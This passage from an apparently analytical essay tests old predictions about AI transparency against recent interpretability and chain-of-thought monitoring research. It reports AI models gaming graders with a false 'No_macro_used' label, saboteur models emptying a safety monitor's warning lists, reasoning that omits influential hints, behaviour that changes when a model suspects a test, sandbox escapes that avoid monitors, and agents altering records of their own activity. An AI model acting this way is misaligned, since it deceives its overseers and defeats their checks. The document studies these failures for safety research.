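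*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows one way this could happen, using a toy model whose workings were known exactly. The tracing tool replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but hid how the model had reached it. The usual pressure to keep explanations short encouraged the error. This is worrying in a tool for finding plans, because a plan is a chain of steps. When researchers find a chain in a graph and confirm it by intervening, as with Dallas, they have good evidence that it exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has none.

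### Probes and Google DeepMind's change of course

A probe is much simpler. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as a harmful request, and record the network's activities *h* for each. They then fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive when the property is present and negative when it is not. The dot means multiplying each activity by its weight and adding up the results. Nobody has to know what the individual neurons do.

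In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and sparse autoencoders could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Users had disguised some of the requests with "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They also included innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a harmful text in capital letters. They expected the autoencoders' features to do well on the unfamiliar cases, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less easily misled by incidental wording.

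| Detector | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all the activities | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Fitted well | Clearly worse than the probe |

Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe given only the autoencoder's copy of the activities also did worse, so the copy had probably lost information about harmful intent. The features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that simpler methods could also reveal such differences.

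The DeepMind team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads it, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a "really boring" technique that works. In December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It had spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' technical scores without learning whether the autoencoders were useful, so it would now work on tasks with measurable results.

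Some readers disagreed. One argued that Newton and Darwin could never have explained in advance how their work would pay off, and that researchers who demand such an explanation will miss the important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. The team left this dispute open, since it did not claim that the ambitious work should stop.

The success of probes supports the weak reading of Amodei and Steinhardt's claim fairly well. Testing a network for one precise thing takes little compute and can be very accurate. But somebody first has to decide what to test for and collect labelled examples, and nobody has thousands of examples of an AI secretly planning to build another AI. In the malaria story, people failed to spot the second AI because they didn't know there was anything to look for.

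### Hunting for planted goals

Researchers can test whether their tools would find an unknown problem by planting one. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective. The model first learned from made-up documents that reward models, the programs that score answers in training, have odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit these preferences and to keep quiet about them. Four teams then had to work out what was wrong with the model (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). According to Amodei, more than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

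Lindsey and colleagues looked inside a model of this kind and found a feature that represented the odd preferences. It was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. The model also tended to follow a requested poem with a second poem about writing the first. Suppressing the feature and several related ones cut the chance of this from about 48 percent to 12 percent. The model's preference for chocolate relied more on other pathways, which didn't involve these features. The results are impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the tool had been trained on the made-up documents.

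People can also find planted goals without looking inside a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a researcher had two hours to sort the five models. He classified all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin flips. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had responded by emptying the monitor's lists of warning signs. The automated agent alone identified only one saboteur, because its summaries lost the damning examples among thousands of other conversations.

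This sets a useful standard for interpretability. If reading a model's output is enough to catch a saboteur, tools for looking inside are useful only on models that hide what they are doing, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide. UK AISI tried a harder case, in which models deliberately did badly on tests unless they received a password. Probes and sparse autoencoders helped to identify these models, but were fragile and missed some. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since provided 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a hidden loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, that they don't admit when asked. It also includes an automated auditor with interchangeable tools, so researchers can measure how much each tool adds.

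### Checks before release

In 2025 interpretability became part of the tests that at least one company runs before releasing a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern *v* in the network's activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model was running:

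new activity = *h* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. The rate rose to about 8 percent. Subtracting a pattern can disturb a model in other ways, so 8 percent isn't necessarily how often the model would misbehave in real use. But the 0 percent was clearly misleading, and the behavioural tests couldn't have shown that by themselves.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed out that simple steering of this kind had worked better here than more complex methods. The team needed only one pattern, not an understanding of the whole model, and it already had a good idea of what the pattern should represent.

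The closest thing yet to Amodei's printout came in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues). The researchers trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives a list of activations from inside the original model and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the paragraphs have to contain the information needed to rebuild it. The rebuilt lists account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

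Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions of its activity kept mentioning a user whose first language was Russian, before the text contained any hint of this. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

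An example from the checks on Claude Mythos Preview closely resembles the malaria story. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable in its script called "No_macro_used" to "True". This is the kind of false label Yudkowsky had warned about, although it was in the model's work and not in the printout. The printout exposed it, as Amodei had hoped. The description of the model's internal activity described the label as a way to mislead a presumed grader, while the model's written output contained none of this. Anyone who read the script could have found the macro, so the method's contribution was evidence about why the label was there.

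The researchers could also check the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading, and a substantial share were false. One, for example, named a historical source that the text never mentioned. More training didn't reduce the share. The researchers therefore trust general themes over details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Nobody can directly check a claim about what the model believes. In one test, the model declined to blackmail an engineer, and the description of its activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To test whether such descriptions meant anything, the researchers made the scenarios more realistic, and the signs of suspicion declined, as expected if the descriptions were meaningful. In 50 records of ordinary programming work, they found such signs in only two, both conversations about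 designing tests.

Yudkowsky had worried that all transparency would have to pass through the AI itself. This method does rely on the AI, because a copy of the model writes the descriptions and could in principle hide information in its choice of words. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The second copy could still rebuild the activities almost as well, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information. This result is reassuring about today's models, but it doesn't show what a much more capable model could do if it had a reason to mislead its readers.

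### How hard it has been

Amodei and Steinhardt's claim was partly right. Researchers can examine a model's internal state and learn things that matter, sometimes quickly, but they can't reliably find a dangerous plan that they weren't already looking for. Yudkowsky's description of systems as opaque at first and only later partly transparent was almost exactly right. The reasoning behind these claims was less accurate. Amodei assumed that builders would decide what the system printed, but with a neural network they first have to discover what there is to print. Yudkowsky expected concepts too alien to translate, but many of the concepts researchers have found are ordinary.

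His remark about what would make Friendly AI easier is not yet testable, because nobody knows how hard it will be to align a system that powerful. Today's models behave better than one might have feared from the smiling-faces example, mostly because they learned from human writing and ratings. If alignment turns out to be easy for that reason, transparency will not have been the key factor.

Amodei's view had changed by April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that people are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers don't understand their own systems, and that this ignorance is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be likely to reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, and would "bet strongly" that it would exist within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent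 to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so it could easily come years before the scan.

Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The work of 2026 made progress towards this, but the tools still produce false statements and miss cases, which leaves a long way to go in a year. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. Anthropic's goal doesn't require that depth of understanding, just as a doctor can detect most diseases without understanding everything about the body.

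Amodei also warned that if developers train a model until the scan looks clean, the model may learn to produce clean scans instead of good behaviour. He compared the scan to a test that researchers keep apart from the training data, which loses its value if they consult it too often. His warning is fairly close to Yudkowsky's concern in 2012 about a program that chooses both its plans and how to explain them.

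### Performance first, understanding second

Karnofsky also asked how much people would want transparency. Yudkowsky replied that, historically, AI researchers first find a method that works and then try to interpret it. They put in more effort if that is easy, but if it's hard, he said, people will "give up on it… and use it anyway, of course." His example was the decision tree, a list of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read. Researchers found that combining many trees gave better answers, and then had to invent new tools to see what the combination was doing.

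Steinhardt objected that even a single decision tree can be hard to read if its questions are complicated. He thought that getting a system to work and understanding it were "interleaved", because "you need to debug the damn thing", which requires some understanding. He also thought that larger systems have a greater need for tools that explain them. Yudkowsky accepted much of this but insisted that the main pressure was towards performance.

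The order of events since then supports Yudkowsky's view. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and published its tracing study of the model five months later. Customers were already using the model by then, and the company's researchers could partly explain its answers about a quarter of the time. A commenter on DeepMind's change of course similarly argued that AI researchers tried to understand thought in the field's first decades, but put that aside with deep learning to improve measurable results.

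Yudkowsky's claim held, except that people did not give up. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. Steinhardt's claim partly held. The case of the Russian answers is the kind of debugging he had in mind, and the 2026 checks took place before release. But developers mostly didn't need to understand their models to make them more capable, because they could measure whether a change worked.

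Hundreds of researchers work on interpretability, far fewer than the many thousands of people who build, train and sell AI models. Companies don't publish separate budgets for interpretability, so outsiders can't properly compare the spending. Amodei wrote that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of new models, and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He acknowledged that he has a commercial interest, because Anthropic hopes to sell explanations to customers who need them.

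In 2013 Amodei asked whether the field's shift towards transparency would have to be two, 10 or 100 times bigger to make a good outcome much more likely. Yudkowsky replied that more effort wouldn't be enough unless the problem turned out to make transparency easy. The number of researchers has grown from a handful to hundreds, perhaps fiftyfold, and reliable detection is still some way off. That fits Yudkowsky's answer, although the systems grew enormously over the same years, so the researchers were trying to read something much larger.

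No leading developer is known to have withheld a model because researchers couldn't read its internal workings. Amodei expects scans of those workings to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models, but in 2025 he opposed mandating them by law because it wasn't clear what the law should require. He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability in their tests.

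The clearest demand for transparency comes from lending. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that he had once come up with a present-day example of machine ethics for Bostrom to use in a book chapter. In it, a bank's neural network rejects applicants with black-sounding names, even though the bank has prohibited the use of race. He hadn't expected this to happen, but by 2013 he believed that something very like it had. Amodei noted that lenders can't use a model that nobody can read where the law requires them to explain their mortgage decisions.

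## Could people trust a system's account of its own reasoning?

A lender that has to explain a refusal could also ask the system itself for its reasons. Karnofsky expected a Tool AI to make this routine, writing in May 2012 that it would give people "transparent views into the AGI's reasoning and predictions", with no reason to fear that it was misleading them on purpose. He thought it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would still be summarising its own calculation.

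Yudkowsky replied that summarising is itself a hard problem. His milder example was Deep Blue's enormous search tree. In his stronger example, a planning system gives you a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and you ask why it would work. The answer depends on how the protein folds, which nobody can work out just by thinking, so even if the explanation is honest and complete, you have to take its most important step on faith.

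At the October 2013 meeting, Amodei objected that Deep Blue wasn't so opaque. He said a program could summarise its search tree by showing the move, the interesting replies to it, and how Deep Blue would respond to each. Yudkowsky accepted this "to some extent", but he was more worried about an AI whose explanations all come from a process with goals. In MIRI's transcript, he imagines asking an AI what colour the sky will be in 20 years. The AI replies that there won't be a sky, because tiny machines will have consumed the Earth, and when asked why, it gives a 20-page explanation. Amodei said he would reject the plan and redesign the AI. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might say that people were going to do it, or that it would happen even sooner if they switched the AI off. Amodei said that acting on such a warning would take very high confidence in the AI's concepts, values and honesty.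 Steinhardt thought that using the AI as an Oracle was already dangerous without this confidence.

One objection to Karnofsky's Google Maps AGI was that if the readout was too complicated, the user could only trust the machine or throw it "in the trash can", and a program clever enough to simplify the readout might manipulate the user. Karnofsky called this a good argument, but he still thought a readable version was possible and deserved more attention.

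Yudkowsky also predicted that people would follow the machine's recommendations without really understanding them. Karnofsky questioned this, but Yudkowsky stood by it. Steinhardt said he never followed Google Maps without understanding its suggestions, because they were so bad.

### Models that write out their reasoning

None of the six predicted that leading AI systems would write pages of ordinary English before answering. Amodei came closest, with a "feedback and readout process" in which an AI explains its steps and people judge whether they make sense. He meant this as a safety feature for designers to add, but developers adopted chain of thought because it improved answers. In 2021 and 2022 researchers found that language models did better on hard questions when asked to write out their reasoning, and developers later trained models to do so at length.

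Writing out its reasoning lets a model do longer calculations. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which put each token through a fixed stack of *L* layers. Results can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but never back down. A calculation the model doesn't write down can therefore have only about *L* steps in a row. Each token the model writes re-enters at the bottom of the stack, so *n* tokens allow up to *n* × *L* steps. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, the limit rises from about 100 steps to 100,000.

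In July 2025, 41 researchers from rival AI companies, universities and other institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that when a plan needs more steps than a model's layers can work through in one pass, the model has to write some of its reasoning as text, where a person or another AI can check it for safety. The text is usually readable because the models learned from human writing. Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done silently, but further training could remove this habit.

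Training also makes the reasoning more candid than an ordinary answer. In the simplest form of training, developers score only the result, so making the reasoning look good doesn't directly raise a model's score. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Yudkowsky had worried about a program that chooses explanations for their effect on the reader. Training that ignores the reasoning creates little pressure to do this, so the chain of thought is closer to Karnofsky's plain display than an ordinary answer is. The pressure returns if developers reward reasoning that looks sensible or safe, which is roughly what Amodei's readout process would have done. Korbak and colleagues warned that such rewards could make the chain of thought a less accurate guide to how models reach decisions, though they thought the rewards might also teach models to reason more safely.

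Even without that pressure, a model's account of its reasoning need not match the computation that produces its answer. The layers do a lot of work for each token, and most of it never appears in writing. Training also rewards correct answers, whether or not the model accurately describes how it reached them. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, while its actual method developed separately during training.

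### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can measure one kind of mismatch by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. They ask the question with and without the hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

mention rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all changed answers).

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or one hidden in the question's metadata, and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. When training rewarded models for using hints, they used them more but mentioned them under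 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on who trained the model and how than on its size. So the low rates reported in 2025 don't hold for all reasoning models.

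A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suspects that the models recognise the hint's influence and deliberately leave it out of their answers. They may also omit it because answers are short. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will often miss something that affected it. The exact figures are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

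Young also describes a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. That helps people looking for harmful influences, but it makes the reasoning text a poor record of how the model solved the puzzles.

These are good tests of whether an explanation is complete, but weaker tests of whether a monitor would catch a dangerous plan. A model can pick up a hint without writing anything down, but a plan with many dependent steps is harder to carry out that way. Korbak and colleagues criticised tests of this kind for not separating what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write.

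### Monitors and what they miss

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor, often another AI, can do its job even if the system's written account leaves out most of its reasoning, as long as it includes the incriminating part.

By late 2026 monitoring was becoming less reliable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two rough indicators at OpenAI: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their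 reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. If so, developers can't expect ordinary progress to solve the problem, because the methods that make models more capable also make them harder to monitor.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from tests of models before their release. The figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result from any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

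In another test, AISI had models try to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which supports AISI's view that monitoring is still useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

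Developers have reported similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, though their reasoning remained transparent when they did. METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

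*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how AI oversight was likely to erode. Seven months later, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that some of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

Developers partly control how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. In *Red Alert* (September 2026), Marcus objected to a technique that OpenAI was reportedly trying, in which models reveal less of their thinking. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the opposite approach, which rewards a model for reasoning that helps others predict its behaviour. This training improved monitorability even in models where it had already declined. Nobody yet knows whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade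 the monitor.

The same paper distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text omits the relevant information, nobody can understand it, or the monitor misjudges clear text. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 treated its targets as simulated for invalid reasons. This is a variant of the third problem, because a monitor that accepted those reasons would have let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

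### When a model suspects a test

A model can also write different reasoning when someone seems to be watching. In 96 percent of cases in AISI's tests, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The models' suspicions were correct, and a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. But the 96 percent rate leaves testers unsure how Mythos would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

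peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. Adding one line, which told the agent that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. The previous version's rate barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, but the drop is large.

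Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 don't show how much awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. In 43 percent of the company's automated audits, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company had said little about the size or direction of the effect.

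Yudkowsky had identified the statistical difficulty in 2013. If you draw 1,000 times from a barrel and nothing goes wrong, he said, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. A standard estimate for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate is

chance of failure after *n* successes = 1 / (*n* + 2),

or 1 in 1,002 here. But this works only if the next draw comes from the same barrel. When a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, real tasks come from another barrel, and 1,000 clean tests reveal much less about the first real one. Yudkowsky expected the break to come when an AI became superintelligent. Tests have begun to lose some of their value well before that.

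### Checking the answer instead

An explanation matters less if you can check the answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works without knowing how somebody found it. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky made this point about proofs, saying that if part of an AI produces them, "you completely don't care" what is producing them, as long as it can't break out of its sandbox and damage the rest of the system. Steinhardt called proofs an extreme case, since people can also use suggestions from a system they don't understand without treating them as final.

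This works best for proofs. In a language such as Lean, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks them all. That let people rely on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof without following the agents' reasoning. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

Yudkowsky's protein is also easier to check than his example suggests. A laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape, even though nobody can verify the folding by thought alone. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. This let biologists trust it more without understanding its reasoning. Finding out whether the protein cures cancer, however, takes years of trials in patients.

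Computer code falls in between. Tests can show that a program does what you asked, but the program in Yudkowsky's malaria story would have passed them while also containing a second AI. Unlike a proof, a program runs after it has been checked, in situations that nobody tested.

| Result | How people can check it | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A program checks every step | That the formal statement says what they meant |
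| Protein structure | Make the protein and measure it | That the protein is useful and safe |
| Computer code | Run tests and read the code | Its behaviour in untested cases |
| Advice on strategy or policy | Compare it with other evidence, then wait | Most of the reasoning |
| An AI's future behaviour | Test it beforehand | That it behaves the same outside tests |

Checks of this kind can also expose a false explanation. When grading software flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug, because the model had seemed so honest in peralice's tests. Comparing the model's descriptions of its solutions with its code showed that the flags were correct. The descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

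The last two rows of the table are the hard cases, and they include much of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, such as help in working out how to make AGI safe. No laboratory can test a proposal for controlling a machine more capable than any that exists, so people would have to rely on the tool's explanation where an error would do the most harm.

### Ordinary and high-stakes use

The scores depend on what the user could lose. Suppose a company's agents handle a million tasks a day and attempt something harmful in 1 task out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 99 percent of these attempts. One attempt a day gets through. The company can tolerate that if the typical harm is a deleted file, but a single miss may be too many if the agents run a power grid or do safety research on their own successors. Misses may also be more common in those settings, because a capable agent would have more reason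 to avoid detection.

| Claim | Ordinary use | High-stakes use |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: the system shows its reasoning and has no reason to mislead | Partly held | Failed |
| Yudkowsky: people will often be unable to follow the explanation | Partly held | Held |
| Yudkowsky: all transparency passes through the system's own goal-directed process | Partly held | Partly held |

These scores apply only to systems that people have built. Nobody has built Karnofsky's tool-AGI, so his claim about it can't be tested yet. For ordinary work, today's models give people a readable and often useful view of their reasoning, which is more than Yudkowsky led anyone to expect. But Karnofsky promised that users would have no reason to fear deliberate deception, and the people responsible for high-stakes systems do have reason to fear it. His argument also failed, because it relied on programmers writing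 the summary step themselves. Today a neural network produces the summary, and training can reward summaries that please the reader.

Yudkowsky was right that people would struggle to follow systems' explanations where it matters most, but the causes are more ordinary than he expected. Models write most of their reasoning in plain language, but there is far too much for people to read, so they use other models to monitor it. The written reasoning may also leave out the part that matters. Yudkowsky's claim about transparency fits written explanations well, since the model produces every word of them. But the claim was too broad, because researchers can also examine a network's activity directly and check many answers independently.

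*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what developers would have to do to rely on written reasoning when the stakes are high. They would have to keep the reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it, and show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. The jump from 6-minute to 40-minute problems makes this harder to show, although solving a mathematics problem without writing out the reasoning is still far from planning a catastrophe that way.

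Yudkowsky remarked in passing that people would follow recommendations they didn't really understand, and in ordinary use they do. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, approve fewer steps in advance than beginners do. Steinhardt checked Google Maps because its suggestions were so bad, a reason that weakens as the suggestions improve.

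## Would AI below human level speed up AI research?

As AI gives better suggestions, it also becomes more useful to the people who build AI. In a May 2011 phone call with Tallinn, which opens their published exchange, Karnofsky predicted that teams of people and computers would surpass human ability in any area of intelligence, including the study of intelligence itself, before a computer did so alone. He saw a good chance that new tools would change how people think about designing an AGI before anyone had built one.

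A week later Tallinn drew a more worrying conclusion from the same idea. He said developers could use early versions of an AGI to help build later ones, much as a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can compile its own next version. In June he added that software teams are always looking for programming talent, so they would probably find ways to use a "fledgling AGI" that could program. Karnofsky agreed that developers would use such tools, and guessed that they might build "specialized sub-intelligences" to improve particular parts of the process in a loop. But he didn't see how a computer dumber than people could rewrite its own code, without help, until it became smarter than they were.

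Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about what an owner would do first with a powerful AI. Tallinn thought the easiest gain by far would come from asking it to improve its own code. Karnofsky answered "Probably not", because he would want medical advances or superweapons as soon as possible. He could easily imagine an AI that cured every disease but couldn't improve its own method of prediction, since evolution had needed millions of years of trial and error to produce the method humans use. Tallinn replied that evolution had selected for the survival of genes, had worked with poor materials, and had only recently produced human thought, so there were probably many easy improvements left to make.

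The order of events so far supports Tallinn's claim, since AI is helping to improve AI while most diseases remain uncured. A developer can often test a change to a program within hours, while a new drug needs years of trials.

By the October 2013 meeting, nobody present doubted that AI below human level would give AI researchers some help. In the transcript MIRI published, Karnofsky asks Yudkowsky whether the practical route to AI is "some agenty, goal-oriented thing that helps you build it", and Yudkowsky answers, "Pretty much, yeah." Steinhardt and Amodei pointed to the tools programmers already had. Amodei expected many more of them, and wasn't sure they would be much less helpful than the goal-driven helper Yudkowsky had in mind. He said developers would get "lots of pieces" of an AGI early and could test each piece as much as they liked.

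They disagreed about how much this help would matter and where it would lead. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Steinhardt thought that AI weaker than people would not have a huge impact on AI research. Yudkowsky expected commercial AI to stay "well below human levels of abstraction". He doubted that a smooth path led from there to superintelligence, because he expected "a sudden jump in the sophistication of concepts you can have". He said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of slowly growing AI disasters that people could plot on "neat charts".

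### Chain reactions in uranium and in research

The idea of a jump goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, because designing machines is one of those activities. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon surveyed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They wrote that the explosion would start after AI reaches human level, when it can copy itself, run on faster hardware and edit its own code. They listed cheaper computing, larger datasets and progress in neuroscience among the things that might hasten human-level AI.

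How strong would the feedback be? Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared it to the first nuclear chain reaction that people produced, in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, so everything depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. Call this number *r*. The same sum works for research. Suppose that each unit of progress made by people improves AI enough for it to add *r* units, that this progress lets it add another *r*², and so on. The total is

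1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is below 1.

If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2, so AI doubles the progress and the process then dies down. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without an explosion, but when *r* is close to 1, a small increase in *r* greatly increases the total.

In Chicago the number was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. It grew slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI research has delays too, since training a large model takes months and building a chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that could avoid these delays by rewriting its own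 software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so the returns soon run out. In a "combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and economic growth speeds up as they do. In an "explosion", a single AI improves itself so quickly that it soon designs its own molecular factories. He attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this.

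Hanson expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did, but he still predicted that a world economy with machine intelligence would double every month to a year, compared with more than 20 years at recent growth rates. He expected no single AI to do more than a small part of the work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts his view that AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would all improve together. Designs would converge on whatever worked, making it easier for one project to use another's advances. Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours instead of years or decades, and he expected the improvement to stay inside one system.

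These accounts differ over what happens once AI is very capable, and cover the period before that in less detail. They still give us two things to measure: how much AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and whether one developer pulls away from the rest.

### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

Most early help came in programming, which is only part of AI research. Researchers also decide what to try, wait for computers to run experiments, and work out what the results mean. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

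1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

This is the rule that Gwern used to show the cost of keeping a person in the loop. Take a project that needs ten weeks, four for writing code and six for everything else. AI makes the coding ten times faster, so it now takes two working days instead of four weeks. The project still takes 6.4 weeks, and its speed has gone up by a factor of only 1.56:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56.

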